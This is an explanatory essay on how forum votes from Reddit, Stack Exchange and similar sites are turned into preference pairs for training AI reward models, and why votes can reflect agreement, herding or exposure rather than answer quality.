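# Forum votes as preference data: telling disagreement apart from low quality

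## How forum votes become training data

Forum votes are the approvals and disapprovals that readers click on posts and comments. Reddit, a discussion site divided into topical boards called subreddits, uses them to decide what to show first. So does Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, a site for programmers. Since at least 2021, AI developers have also trained language models on these votes, on the assumption that the answer with more votes is better.

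"Better" here means higher in quality. A good answer serves the person who asked by being correct, relevant, supported and clear, whether or not a given reader likes its conclusion. Votes can reflect this quality, but they can also reflect whether the voter agrees with the conclusion. A downvote from a reader who dislikes a careful answer's conclusion counts the same as a downvote for carelessness, so the vote total can't be used to tell them apart.

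The vote score is the public total, usually upvotes minus downvotes. Reddit starts every comment at 1, so a comment with five upvotes and two downvotes shows a score of 4. So does a comment with three upvotes and no downvotes, or one with forty upvotes and thirty-seven downvotes. On Stack Exchange, the person who asked the question can also accept an answer, which marks that answer separately from the votes.

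### From pairs to a reward

A language model first learns to continue text. Developers then tune it towards answers that people prefer, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, the model writes answers and receives a numerical reward for each, and training makes answers with higher rewards more likely. People can't score every answer, so developers train a second model to do it. This reward model, which some papers call a preference model, takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number.

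A reward model learns from preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt, one labelled preferred and the other rejected. Usually a paid annotator reads both answers and chooses between them, but with forum data the answer with the higher vote score is labelled preferred. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) print several of the pairs used to train their reward model of the same name, which they built for Alibaba's Qwen language models. In one, a beginner in New York asks where to find part-time front-end web work without having to learn server-side programming. An answer with 11 votes warns that even front-end specialists need some server-side knowledge, and advises starting with small jobs. An answer with 8 votes advises building a portfolio first by making sample pages for family friends and volunteer groups. The second answer is labelled "rejected", although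 neither is wrong and eight votes is hardly a rejection in the ordinary sense. The labels record only which answer had more votes.

To turn such labels into rewards, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, starts from the idea that every item has a hidden strength p, and that a judge picks item A over item B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If each strength is written as e raised to a reward r, the formula becomes

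P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If answers A and B have equal rewards, the probability that A is preferred is 50%. It rises to about 73% if A's reward is one point higher, and to about 88% if it is two points higher. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it. Since both answers in a pair always belong to the same prompt, a reward of 3 has meaning only in comparison with the rewards of other answers to that prompt.

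Fitting starts from an ordinary language model. Developers replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that turns the network's internal state at the end of the answer into a single number. They run both answers of a pair through the network and compute a loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

If the two rewards are equal, the loss is about 0.69. The loss falls to about 0.13 if the preferred answer already leads by two points, and rises to about 2.13 if it trails by two points. Each training step changes the network's weights to lower the average loss over a batch of pairs (10,000 in WorldPM's main runs). Pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round have a large effect on the weights, while those it already ranks correctly and confidently have very little. Over millions of pairs, the network comes to rely on whatever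 features of a text best predict its label, because the training has no other target.

Developers then use the finished reward model in one of two main ways. The first is reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the variant that Wang and colleagues use, the language model writes a group of answers to one prompt and the reward model scores them all. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four answers receive rewards of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 3.0. The average is 1.5, so the third answer has an advantage of zero, the last has about +1.6, and the first two have negative advantages. Training makes answers like the last one more likely and answers like the first two less likely. A penalty term limits how far the model can drift from its starting point.

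The other use of the reward model is best-of-N selection, which leaves the language model unchanged. The language model writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Wang and colleagues set N at 64 in some tests. Both uses amplify small differences in reward, so a feature that only slightly raises an answer's reward will appear far more often in answers chosen from 64 than in the language model's answers overall.

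### Construction rules in four datasets

Developers can turn vote scores into preference pairs in many ways, and their choices differ more than the phrase "trained on votes" suggests.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, describe an early large-scale use of forum votes at the AI company Anthropic. They added a stage, called preference model pre-training, between a model's general training on text and its later training on a small set of human judgements. Stack Exchange was one of three public sources for this stage. They scored each Stack Exchange answer by taking the base-2 logarithm of one plus its upvotes, rounding to the nearest whole number, and adding one point if the asker had accepted the answer. Answers with a negative vote count got −1. They then sampled two answers with different scores for each question, skipping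 questions where they could not find two. This gave 5.8 million training pairs.

For Reddit, they paired comment threads that were identical up to the last comment, and labelled the thread whose last comment had more upvotes as better. They dropped deleted comments and comments by bots, and used only subreddits that they believed had the best data, including askscience, AskHistorians, relationship_advice, philosophy and changemyview, where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. Reddit contributed 1.1 million pairs. The third source, Wikipedia, involves no votes. When an editor undid a change as suspected vandalism, they labelled the restored text as better and the vandalised text as worse, which gave another 1.4 million pairs. The remaining pairs, about 70% of the mixture, came from Stack Exchange.

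Askell and colleagues split each ranked pair, A above B, into two comparisons before training. In the first, answer A labelled "good" had to beat answer A labelled "bad". In the second, answer B labelled "bad" had to beat answer B labelled "good". The model therefore learned to call A good and B bad without ever comparing them directly. The researchers used the split version because it transferred better to later tasks. They suggest that a ranking learned from a forum may differ from the one needed for the later data, so that a model has to unlearn it, and that a coarse division into good and bad leaves less to unlearn. But the split also labels the lower-ranked answer bad even when it was only less popular. The portfolio advice with 8 votes (compressed score 3), paired with the rival with 11 (compressed score 4), would have entered training as an example of a bad answer if the asker had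 accepted neither.

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which followed in 2023, has 385,563 pairs from 18 subreddits and stricter rules. Stanford researchers chose subreddits with at least 100,000 subscribers where posts ask something, readers value comments for their helpfulness, and comments need some grounding in fact. A post had to have a score of at least 10 and each comment a score of at least 2. The researchers excluded edited posts, adult content, and comments by moderators, deleted users and the person who had asked. They included a pair only if the higher-scoring comment was not posted first, because early comments collect votes merely by being visible longer.

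Both comments in an SHP pair must have a score of at least 2. Since a Reddit comment starts at 1, even the "rejected" comments received more upvotes than downvotes. This threshold helps keep out spam and abuse, but it also excludes well-argued comments that a subreddit voted below it. The sampling also leans towards popular material, because the researchers began with each subreddit's thousand highest-scoring posts of all time and used Reddit's search to find similar ones.

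SHP's topics are mostly practical. The largest board is askengineers, with 62,888 pairs, followed by askbaking and askculinary. But changemyview supplies 41,646 pairs, about 11% of the total, and askphilosophy and asksocialscience add about 14,600 more. So a significant share of the dataset comes from contested questions, on which informed people disagree because of values, politics or unsettled evidence, even though its builders meant the labels to reflect helpfulness. A successor, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, adds Stack Exchange to Reddit and contains between one and ten million pairs.

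WorldPM is the largest of these efforts and has the simplest rule. Wang and colleagues collected votes from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora, and chose Stack Exchange after comparing models trained on each. For each question, they randomly sampled two answers with different net votes and labelled the one with more as preferred. The asker's acceptance counted as one more upvote. They set no minimum gap, so an answer with two votes beat an answer with one. Most questions on Stack Exchange have a single answer and many answers have no votes, so the team discarded questions that could not yield a pair. This left about 15 million pairs, on which they trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They then tuned the largest model further on in-house preference data and used it as the reward model in reinforcement learning for a language model from Qwen, a major developer.

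WorldPM's rule and Anthropic's 2021 rule can produce different preferences from the same votes. If two answers have 8 and 10 votes and neither is accepted, both get a compressed score of 3 under the 2021 rule, so they cannot form a pair. Under WorldPM's rule, the answer with 10 votes is preferred. If an accepted answer has 15 votes and a rival has 20, the 2021 rule gives the accepted answer 4 + 1 = 5 and the rival 4, so the accepted answer is preferred. WorldPM's rule gives them 16 and 20, so the rival is preferred. In cases like this, a model trained with the 2021 rule learns to favor the asker's choice, while one trained with WorldPM's rule learns to favor the voters' choice. Neither paper gives much justification for its weight for acceptance, and it is not obvious which weight is right.

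StackLLaMA (2023), an open recipe from the AI company Hugging Face, came between the Anthropic and Qwen projects and spread the practice. Its data, Hugging Face's *StackExchange Paired*, consists of better-rated and worse-rated answers to the same question, with at most ten pairs per question. The tutorial, Hugging Face's *Using LLaMA models with TRL*, contains code for the whole process, from a reward model trained on 100,000 of these pairs to the reinforcement learning loop. In the model card, Hugging Face's *Llama-se-rm-peft*, the developers say the aim is to generate answers "that would have been rated more highly" on Stack Exchange, which is a claim about ratings rather than quality. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, makes the data easy for other developers to use with a ready-made loader, PyTorch's *stack_exchange_paired_dataset*. Hugging Face also reused Stack Exchange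 preferences to tune the later Llama 2 model by a method that needs no separate reward model.

### Why developers use votes

The most obvious reason to train on forum votes is that paid preference data is expensive. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract costs about $500,000, with weekly batches delivered over about six weeks, and he expects teams to throw away much of the early data. Buyers must also write detailed instructions, book annotators well ahead, and have their training systems ready before the first batch arrives. Forum votes already exist, and voters don't need instructions. Askell and colleagues say they turned to public data because good human feedback is expensive.

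Votes are also plentiful. Wang and colleagues collected 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange, while the three preference datasets on which they later fine-tuned WorldPM hold about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 samples. Votes also cover a range of subjects that is hard to buy. A vendor can hire programmers, but it would struggle to find people who know about typesetting software, old engines and medieval trade as well.

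Forum questions also come from people who want the answers, whereas annotators often work from prompts written to collect data. In one SHP post, a person with ten pounds of raspberries to take apart has been using tweezers and asks for a faster way. A data vendor would be unlikely to commission that question. The people who answer often know the subject from practice, and some of those who vote have had the same problem.

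Forum users still vote for free, but access to their votes may cost money. Stack Overflow now markets more than 58 million questions and answers for training language models, and advertises the "feedback signals from users and moderators" that come with them. The official public archive of Stack Exchange data has ended, but volunteers maintain an unofficial replacement on Hugging Face, the *Stack Exchange data dump*, with material up to 31 March 2026.

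Another drawback of votes, unrelated to disagreement, is that people wrote the answers being compared. Lambert reports that preference data works best when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because each model has its own habits of phrasing and makes its own mistakes. This is one reason to train on votes first and then on a smaller set of comparisons made for the purpose, as both Anthropic and Qwen did. A bias in the votes may then fade during the later stage, or it may persist on questions where the later comparisons provide little evidence, which likely include contested ones.

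### Five premises

The inference that a model should answer like the answers that got more votes rests on the five premises below. None has to hold perfectly. If pairs are mislabelled at random, the fitted rewards move closer together, but good answers still score higher on average, and millions of pairs make up for the noise. Errors that consistently favour the same kind of answer do not cancel out, however large the dataset, and the formula treats them as part of what people prefer.

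1. **A vote judges quality.** Voters reward answers for being correct, relevant, supported and clear, and do not vote on whether they share the conclusion. Stanford concedes part of this point for SHP: the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one.

2. **Voters judge independently.** Each voter forms an opinion of the answer without leaning on the score already displayed. If visible scores sway later voters, an effect known as herding, a hundred votes may contain far fewer than a hundred judgements. Stanford warns that SHP's labels may differ from those that users would give if they voted without seeing the score.

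3. **Readers saw the rival answers equally.** The two answers in a pair had the same exposure, meaning that about as many potential voters saw each of them. Otherwise the score partly measures when an answer arrived and where the site displayed it. SHP's timestamp rule is an attempt to deal with this premise; the 2021 Anthropic rules and WorldPM's contain nothing comparable.

4. **The total speaks for the people the model will serve.** This has two parts. The voters must resemble the eventual users, and adding up their votes must be a fair way to combine their views when they differ. On the first part, Hugging Face notes that most respondents to Stack Overflow's 2022 survey were White or European men aged 25 to 34. The second part would remain a problem even with a perfectly representative crowd, because a score cannot show whether the minority voted against a bad answer or against an unwelcome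 one.

5. **A reward model trained on the totals learns quality and passes it on.** Even if the first four premises held, the model would see only texts and labels, and it could reach the right labels by way of length, tone or formatting. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists helpfulness, honesty, taste and the annotator's culture among the things that a reward model compresses into its single number. The language model then has to learn the quality from that number, and not whatever else raised it.

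## Quality and agreement: what a vote expresses

The first premise, that a vote judges quality, can fail for reasons other than disagreement. A reader may downvote an answer because its author was insulting or posted it on the wrong board.

We can separate agreement from quality by imagining how a vote would change if one property of the answer were different. Suppose the author had argued for the opposite conclusion with the same care. If the voter would then have voted the other way, the vote expressed agreement, meaning how well the answer's conclusion matched the voter's opinion. If the vote would have changed only after someone corrected an error, added a missing source or clarified a confusing paragraph, it expressed quality.

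Other reasons for voting can be distinguished in the same way. A downvote for rudeness would disappear if the author made the same points politely, and an upvote for a joke would disappear if the joke were removed. Whether a post breaks the rules depends on the forum. A link to the author's own shop may be the most useful reply to someone looking for saffron and still break a board's rule against advertising. An off-topic answer is low in quality if it ignores the question, but a good answer can also be off topic because the question itself doesn't belong on the board.

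These faults often occur together. The blog post *The Fluff Principle and other thoughts on community* quotes an essay by Paul Graham, the founder of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. In it, Graham divided bad comments into mean ones and stupid ones. He thought mean comments were more likely than others to be stupid as well, but that the two faults needed different remedies. So a vote against meanness is some evidence of low quality, but only because of this correlation.

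### Four cases

Suppose someone on a board for gun owners asks whether a waiting period for handgun purchases prevents suicides. One answer goes through the main studies, explains their weaknesses and concludes that waiting periods probably do. Most readers oppose waiting periods and vote the answer down, so its low score reflects their disagreement even though its quality is high.

A second reply to the same question says only that criminals ignore gun laws anyway. It offers no evidence and doesn't address suicide, which the question was about. Readers vote it up because they like the conclusion. If a developer makes a preference pair from these two answers and treats the label as a judgement of quality, the label will be wrong. On a board for supporters of gun control, a careless answer in favour of waiting periods could get more votes than a careful one against them for the same reason.

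Suppose a programmer asks why a loop never ends, and someone identifies the missing line but calls the programmer too lazy to read the manual. The fix works, so the answer's quality is high. A reader can downvote the insult without misjudging that quality or disagreeing with the answer. A chatbot developer may welcome the downvote, because few people want a chatbot that insults them. But the label applies to the whole text, so a reward model can learn to avoid the insult without also learning to avoid the fix only if other pairs in the data separate the two.

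The distinction between quality and agreement is weakest for questions of pure taste. If someone asks which of two photographs looks better above a sofa, an answer can still be more or less useful, for example by taking the colour of the wall into account. Otherwise, judging the answer good is the same as agreeing with it. In such cases, researchers can use the majority's choice as the ground truth. *GuessTheKarma* (2018), an online game built to test Reddit scores, did this with pairs of images posted on Reddit, each judged by several players. It is hard to see what other standard it could have used. For questions like this, the first premise causes little trouble, and the harder one is the fourth, about whose taste the total represents.

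### Contested questions

Correctness is part of quality, and this creates a harder problem than taste does. A voter who believes that a conclusion is false will also believe that the answer is bad. They can follow a rule against downvoting for disagreement and still downvote every answer from the other side.

Many questions can be settled by a test, such as running the code or baking the cake, but no test settles the conclusion on a contested question. Readers may still be able to check parts of an answer, and how much they can check depends on why people disagree. When the evidence is unsettled, readers can check whether an answer reports it fairly and with appropriate confidence. When people disagree about values, two readers may accept every fact in the answer and still reject each other's conclusions. Politics makes both kinds of disagreement worse, because a conclusion also shows which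 side its author is on.

The quality of an answer to a contested question therefore has to rest on features that supporters and opponents could both recognise, not on whether its conclusion is right. These features include accurate quotation, relevant evidence, a serious reply to the best objection, and no more confidence than the evidence allows. Voters can apply this standard, but it takes more effort than deciding whether they like the conclusion.

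In *Linguistic Characterization of Divisive Topics Online*, Beel, Xiang and colleagues (2021) distinguish divisive topics from contentious conversations, because people can discuss a divisive topic calmly. They collected 3,138 Reddit conversations about abortion, climate change and gun control, and counted a conversation as contentious if its proportion of upvotes was in the lowest quarter. Many of the conversations were not contentious by this measure. A high proportion of upvotes may mean that the discussion was calm or that nearly everyone on the board already agreed, so a developer can't conclude from a lack of downvotes that a question is uncontested.

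### What sites ask of voters

Sites give voters different instructions. Under Reddit's official etiquette, users should upvote what contributes to the discussion and should not downvote a post just because they dislike it (Lu, 2026, *Advice perceptions and upvote pragmatics*). Following the etiquette is voluntary.

On Stack Exchange, the tooltips on the voting arrows beside an answer read "This answer is useful" and "This answer is not useful". But each site also has a companion site called Meta, where users discuss how to run the main site. Votes on a feature proposal there express support or opposition, however well the author explained it. A developer who collected preference pairs from both the main sites and the Meta sites would be treating two kinds of vote as the same.

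The voting guidance of Codidact, another network of question-and-answer communities, tells members of a religion community not to upvote a post just because it comes from the "right" denomination, and to judge answers by their content in the context of the question.

Hacker News takes the opposite position. Graham told users there that it was fine to use the arrows to express agreement or disagreement. This was one person's view of how a forum should work, and in *What I've Learned from Hacker News* Graham called the site an experiment in a very young field. However, nobody can downvote a submitted link on the site. When Stack Overflow's *the value of downvoting or how hacker news gets it wrong* discussed the design in 2009, users could downvote comments only after earning 100 points of karma, a running total based on other people's votes.

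On Stack Overflow, a user needs 15 reputation points to vote up and 125 to vote down, and each downvote on an answer takes two points from its author and one from the voter. These rules probably deter some people from downvoting out of mere dislike, but they may also deter people with a good reason. Krishtul, Shahin and colleagues (2022), in *Human Values Violations in Stack Overflow*, read 2,000 comments on the site and found 315 objecting that a question or answer violated some human value, such as privacy. One commenter, for instance, pointed out that spammers could use a highly voted answer to send thousands of unwanted emails. About 76% of the posts that drew such objections had no downvotes at all. Other readers may have thought the objections mistaken, but the votes on a post often don't reflect a serious written complaint about it.

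The instruction on Stack Exchange's main sites comes closest of these to defining a vote as a judgment of quality, which gives some support to the developers who relied on it. However, an instruction only describes what a vote is supposed to mean, and voters may vote for other reasons.

### How people use the arrows

Graham and Rodriguez (2021), in *The Sociomateriality of Rating and Ranking Devices on Social Media*, analysed more than half a million Reddit comments containing words such as "upvote" and "downvote". They found that users rarely vote, or talk about voting, as the platform intends, and that they mostly disregard Reddit's rules and make and enforce their own. People are probably more likely to mention votes when a vote has annoyed them, so the comments may exaggerate how often voters break the rules. The comments still show that users attach many meanings to votes.

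The subreddit r/unpopularopinion offers an informal test of whether a rule can stop people from voting based on agreement. Members are supposed to upvote unpopular opinions, which often means upvoting views they reject. *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion* (2019) reports that many vote for what they agree with anyway. Reddit's redesigned website and mobile app don't show the reminder of the rule, and people from outside the subreddit can vote without knowing it. But ignorance isn't the only reason, since one member who knew the rule still didn't downvote popular opinions, and members can find it emotionally taxing to upvote views that offend them.

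Lu asked people directly what their votes meant. In an experiment, 180 participants each read a real request for advice about a family conflict and one of four versions of a reply. After voting, they could say that they agreed with the advice, liked it, found it valuable, wanted to see more like it or wanted to make it more visible, or they could give their own reason. Lu concludes that a single upvote covers many meanings of varying strength, which go beyond what Reddit's creators intended.

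The four replies differed in whether the adviser offered encouragement and whether the adviser gave some personal background. Lu chose these two features because they had the strongest association with higher scores in an earlier study of 6,621 advice comments on Reddit. Encouragement can help someone in distress, but "you're a great parent" adds nothing to the advice that follows it. A reward model trained on such comments could learn to open with praise whether or not the advice is good.

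In *The Language of Approval*, Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2026) used 11 million posts from 100 subreddits to estimate how much the wording of a Reddit post affects its score, adjusting for the author's history, the time of posting and the community. Each standard deviation of improvement in clarity and readability raised the odds of a high score by about 40%. This supports the premise that votes partly reflect quality, because clarity is part of quality. Toxic language lowered the odds by only about 5%. Tentative language also lowered them, which is a problem for contested questions, where an accurate answer often has to be tentative. The estimates depend on the researchers having adjusted for everything that affects both wording and score. The study covered only posts that open a discussion, so the effects on answers may differ.

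Some votes can't be judgements of quality, because the voter hasn't read what they are voting on. *Consumers and Curators* (2017) tracked what Reddit users opened before they voted on a post. Only about 17% of participants looked at the content or the comments before at least 80% of their votes. The rest often voted after seeing little more than a headline. This problem is likely smaller for answers, since the text of a comment is usually visible next to its voting arrow.

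### The same review under two books

Amazon asks its customers "Was this review helpful to you?", which seems to be a question about quality alone. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Kossinets and colleagues (2009) investigated what the answers depend on in *How Opinions are Received by Online Communities*. They collected more than four million reviews of about 675,000 books and focused on the million or so reviews with at least ten helpfulness votes. For each of these, they compared the helpfulness ratio, which is the share of voters who called the review helpful, with the distance between the review's star rating and the book's average rating.

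Reviews with ratings close to the average had the highest ratios, and the ratio fell steadily as the distance from the average grew. The researchers considered four explanations. Voters might reward reviews that match the consensus, reward reviews that match their own opinion, or be impressed by harsh critics. Or people whose ratings are close to the average might write better reviews, in which case the votes would measure quality.

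The evidence contradicted the idea about harsh critics. Among reviews equally far from the average, favourable ones generally had higher ratios than unfavourable ones.

To test whether better writing explained the pattern, the researchers compared copied Amazon reviews, which were equal in quality but appeared among different ratings. They found 8,313 pairs in which at least 70% of the sentences were nearly identical but the two copies were posted under different books or courses. In one pair, a language teacher complains of a "skull splitting migraine headache" from a course that teaches Chinese through songs, and the other copy makes the same complaint about the Korean course. The Chinese copy had 26 helpful votes out of 30 (87%), and the Korean copy had 7 out of 11 (64%).

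One pair with so few votes proves nothing. The average difference across all the pairs was close to zero, but many copies appeared in almost identical circumstances. When the researchers grouped the pairs by how far each copy's star rating was from its product's average, the copy closer to the average tended to have the higher ratio. The difference was statistically significant in most of the comparisons between groups, and no significant difference went the other way. Writing quality can't explain this, since the text was nearly the same.

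But the pairs don't hold everything constant, because a complaint may be fair to one course and unfair to another. A reader who downvotes the unfair copy is judging the review's quality. On this view, a product's average rating is close to the truth, and reviews far from it are misleading. The researchers didn't measure product quality directly, but they argue that their other results don't fit this explanation.

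Those results concern books that divided their readers. When a book's ratings varied little, reviews near the average did best. When ratings varied widely, reviews near the average had lower ratios than those on either side. This pattern fits voters rewarding reviews close to their own opinions, because few people held a middling opinion. If voters had been rewarding closeness to the consensus, reviews near the average should still have done best.

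The researchers put this second idea into a simple model. A share p of voters are fans of the book, and the rest are critics. The fans' opinions cluster around one rating with distribution f, and the critics' opinions cluster around a lower one with distribution g. Each voter calls a review helpful if its rating is close to his or her own. The share of voters who find a review with rating x helpful is then roughly proportional to

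h(x) = p·f(x) + (1 − p)·g(x).

Suppose 60% of voters are fans with opinions around 4.7 stars, and 40% are critics with opinions around 1.7. The average is 3.5, but hardly anyone thinks the book deserves that rating. A review that weighs the book's strengths against its weaknesses and gives it three or four stars will disappoint both groups. The researchers proved that h has a single peak when the two groups are close together and a dip between them when they are far enough apart. This matches the change they saw on Amazon as disagreement increased. They found the same general pattern on Amazon's British, German and Japanese sites, although in Japan critical reviews of divisive books did better than favourable ones.

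Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues never observed what any voter thought of a book, and they acknowledge that other models might fit the data. Book reviews are also largely matters of taste, so agreement probably affects votes more there than it does on answers about plumbing. Still, Amazon's question about helpfulness is much like Stack Exchange's label about usefulness, and Amazon's wording didn't stop agreement from affecting the votes.

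Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which Liu and colleagues tried to measure review quality independently of votes. They had people re-rate 4,909 digital camera reviews by thoroughness, and the new ratings didn't correlate well with Amazon's helpfulness votes. An independent measure like this is valuable, but it isn't automatically more correct than the votes, because thoroughness is only one idea of quality. A one-line review that points out a serious flaw in another review could be very helpful but would score badly for thoroughness. The two re-raters also put about 12.5% of the reviews in different categories, even though they worked from the same written standard.

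### Downvotes across political lines

For *Understanding Online Discussion Across Difference* (2024), Magu, Mathan Kumar and colleagues interviewed twenty Reddit users who post about US gun policy, half in favour of stricter regulation and half against. Ten of the twenty raised downvoting as an obstacle to discussion between the two sides.

People on both sides of the gun control debate complained about downvotes. An opponent of gun control said that the longer a dissenter argues, the more karma they lose, without persuading anybody. A supporter described "an online army just downvoting your posts". Reddit users call this brigading, and it lets outsiders push down a post that a subreddit's own members would welcome. Reddit also collapses a comment once its score falls to about −5, so most readers no longer see it. One participant wanted a way to register agreement or disagreement separately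 from the ordinary votes.

These are the recollections of people whose posts were downvoted. They can easily blame readers' politics when the argument was poor, and the researchers did not rate the quality of the downvoted posts. The interviews are good evidence that users expect downvotes for dissent, but weaker evidence of how often dissent is the real reason.

The expectation also influences what people write. For *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025) collected 439 survey responses from twelve politically oriented subreddits. They found that people who believed they held a minority opinion kept it to themselves 72.1% of the time, and were half as likely to post as people who believed that most of the community agreed with them. The researchers had chosen topics that members considered acceptable to discuss, so the rules would not have excluded these opinions.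 An answer that nobody posts can't appear in a preference pair, even as the rejected one.

Records of actual votes also show that the audience matters. In *Extracting Inter-community Conflicts in Reddit*, Datta and Adar (2018) searched all public Reddit comments from 2016 for people whose comments were mostly upvoted in one subreddit and mostly downvoted in another. They found 23,409, about 2% of the users who had written more than 100 comments. Of these, 82% were mostly downvoted in only one subreddit, so they did not write badly everywhere. Datta and Adar interpret the downvotes as a community's response to behaviour that violates its norms, and some of these people may have visited a rival board to provoke its members. Others may have written as they always did, but for readers who disagreed with them. The vote counts fit both explanations. The group is also small, although Datta and Adar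 left out Reddit's largest general boards, including its main news boards.

### Questions with checkable answers

Defenders of forum votes can fairly answer much of this evidence by pointing out that most of the training pairs concern practical questions, where readers who agree with a correct answer usually also judge it good. A programmer who tries a suggested fix and sees the error disappear will agree with the answer because it is good. Someone who came to the page with the wrong idea can test it and learn that it is wrong. If a dataset consists mainly of such questions, using agreement as a stand-in for quality does little harm.

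The reply depends on voters being able to notice what makes an answer good. Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, tested this for security, which experts can check but ordinary users often can't. They collected Stack Overflow answers containing Java code for tasks such as encryption and secure connections, and selected those whose code also appeared elsewhere on the site in nearly the same form. They then checked the code by hand against a fixed list of known weaknesses, and counted an answer as insecure if any of its code had one. This gave 785 secure answers and 644 insecure ones.

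The insecure answers had an average score of 14 and the secure ones an average of 5, but Chen and colleagues found no detectable tendency for either group to score higher. They used a Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether answers in one group tend to rank above answers in the other, and the p-value was 0.97. A few very popular insecure answers probably account for the gap between the averages. The gap therefore doesn't show that voters prefer insecure code, and a reader can learn almost nothing from a score about whether the code is secure.

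Acceptance by the asker was no better an indicator of security. Askers had accepted 38% of the secure answers and 37% of the insecure ones, so the extra point that Anthropic's 2021 rule gave to accepted answers would have added no information about security in this sample.

Disagreement played little part in this. A typical insecure answer helped someone whose program couldn't connect to a server because it couldn't verify the server's certificate. The suggested code turned off verification, which let the program connect. Other people with the same problem voted for the answer because it was simple and it worked. Most of them tested only whether the program connected, so they agreed with the answer and thought it was good, but missed a serious security fault.

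Chen and colleagues compared secure and insecure answers across many different questions, so their study doesn't show how votes rank two rival answers to the same question, which is the comparison a preference pair makes. The discussions containing insecure answers also had about twice as many views on average. Some answers were reasonable when people first voted for them. Several of those recommending TLS 1.0, an older connection standard, appeared before researchers broke it. In another case, the accepted answer to a 2011 question about encrypting text recommended DES, an insecure cipher. Commenters later pointed out the weakness, and somebody posted a secure alternative in 2013. By then the first answer had had two years to collect votes, and Stack Overflow does not cancel old votes when an answer turns out to be unsafe.

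## Conformity: votes that follow earlier votes

Anyone who opened the DES question after 2013 could see both answers' scores before judging the code, and the insecure answer had had two more years to collect votes. The second premise assumes that voters judge independently, in which case the displayed scores should not affect their votes. But if voters rely on those scores, some later votes only repeat earlier ones.

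A long run of upvotes isn't enough to show herding. Suppose an answer on a gardening board recommends compost over fertiliser and has 40 upvotes, and one more reader upvotes it. This reader may know little about soil and take the earlier votes as evidence, assuming that 40 gardeners are probably right. Or the reader may copy the earlier votes without wondering whether they were right. Or the reader may have preferred compost for years and would have upvoted the answer if nobody else had. The score rises by one in each case, but only the first two count as herding, because the displayed score influenced the vote. The third vote is independent, although it may express agreement with the answer rather than a judgement of its quality.

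Researchers can detect herding by adding votes to comments at random. A random vote is unrelated to how good a comment is or what the community already believes, so any change in later votes must come from the added vote. Checking whether comments with high scores go on to collect more upvotes can't detect herding, since good comments would do that anyway.

### A random first vote

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, ran this experiment on an unnamed news site similar to Reddit. Over five months, they randomly chose 4,049 of 101,281 new comments to upvote and 1,942 to downvote as soon as they appeared. The rest served as controls.

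The first person to view a comment given a false upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than the first viewer of a control comment. For example, if 50 in 1,000 first viewers would upvote a comment without the false upvote, 66 would upvote it with one. Viewers did not downvote these comments more often than the controls, so nothing cancelled the false vote, and its effect accumulated. The comments ended with ratings 25% higher on average. They were also 30% more likely to reach a score of 10, according to Aral's article *The Problem With Online Ratings* in MIT Sloan Management Review.

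*Meta*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, notes that the site studied in the paper did not sort comments by popularity. An extra vote therefore didn't move a comment up the page, where more people would read it, so the result is unusually clean evidence of herding.

The false downvotes made later viewers more likely to downvote, as herding would predict, but increased their likelihood of upvoting even more. Comments given a false downvote ended with about the same ratings as the controls.

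Several things probably contributed to this asymmetry. Aral told MIT News that people are more sceptical of negative social influence and more inclined to correct it. Both kinds of false vote also led more people to vote, and because users of this site tended to upvote, the extra votes added to the effect of a false upvote and countered that of a false downvote. The site also let users mark one another as liked or disliked. A press report reposted by Observatório da Imprensa says that a commenter's friends tended to correct a false downvote, while enemies didn't bother to correct a false upvote. On a site with harsher voters or no friendships, false downvotes might well have lasted.

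A false upvote could also raise scores without changing anyone's mind, if it merely attracted people who upvote almost everything. Muchnik and colleagues could test this because they observed the same users repeatedly. Taylor, in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, reports little evidence that the false votes attracted a different kind of voter, but reports that groups of users did change how often they voted up instead of down. Some of the effect was therefore a change in people's judgements. We can't tell from the votes whether these people took the first vote as evidence or just copied it.

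The effect also varied by topic. False upvotes raised final ratings in politics, culture and society, and business, but the researchers detected no herding in economics, IT, fun or general news. Matthew Jackson, an economist at Stanford, asked whether subjective or emotional issues might be more prone to herding. Politics fits that idea, but "fun" is also subjective, and there is no obvious reason for business to differ from economics. Some of the variation could be chance. The 4,049 upvoted comments were spread over at least seven topics, an average of fewer than 600 each, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect. If politics really is more prone to herding, votes are less independent on questions where readers are also likely to vote for what they agree with.

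### Random votes on Reddit

Glenski, Johnston and Weninger (2015), in *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces*, applied the method to Reddit. Every two minutes between September 2013 and January 2014, their program picked the newest post and assigned it an upvote, a downvote or no vote, with equal probability. It cast any vote after a random delay of up to an hour and recorded the post's score four days later. The researchers removed their own vote from the score before comparing the groups.

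Across 93,019 posts, an upvote raised the average final score by 11.02% and a downvote lowered it by 5.15%. A few very popular posts dominate these averages. An extra upvote left the median score at 2, while a downvote lowered it to 1. Upvoted posts were 24.6% more likely than controls to reach a score of 2,000.

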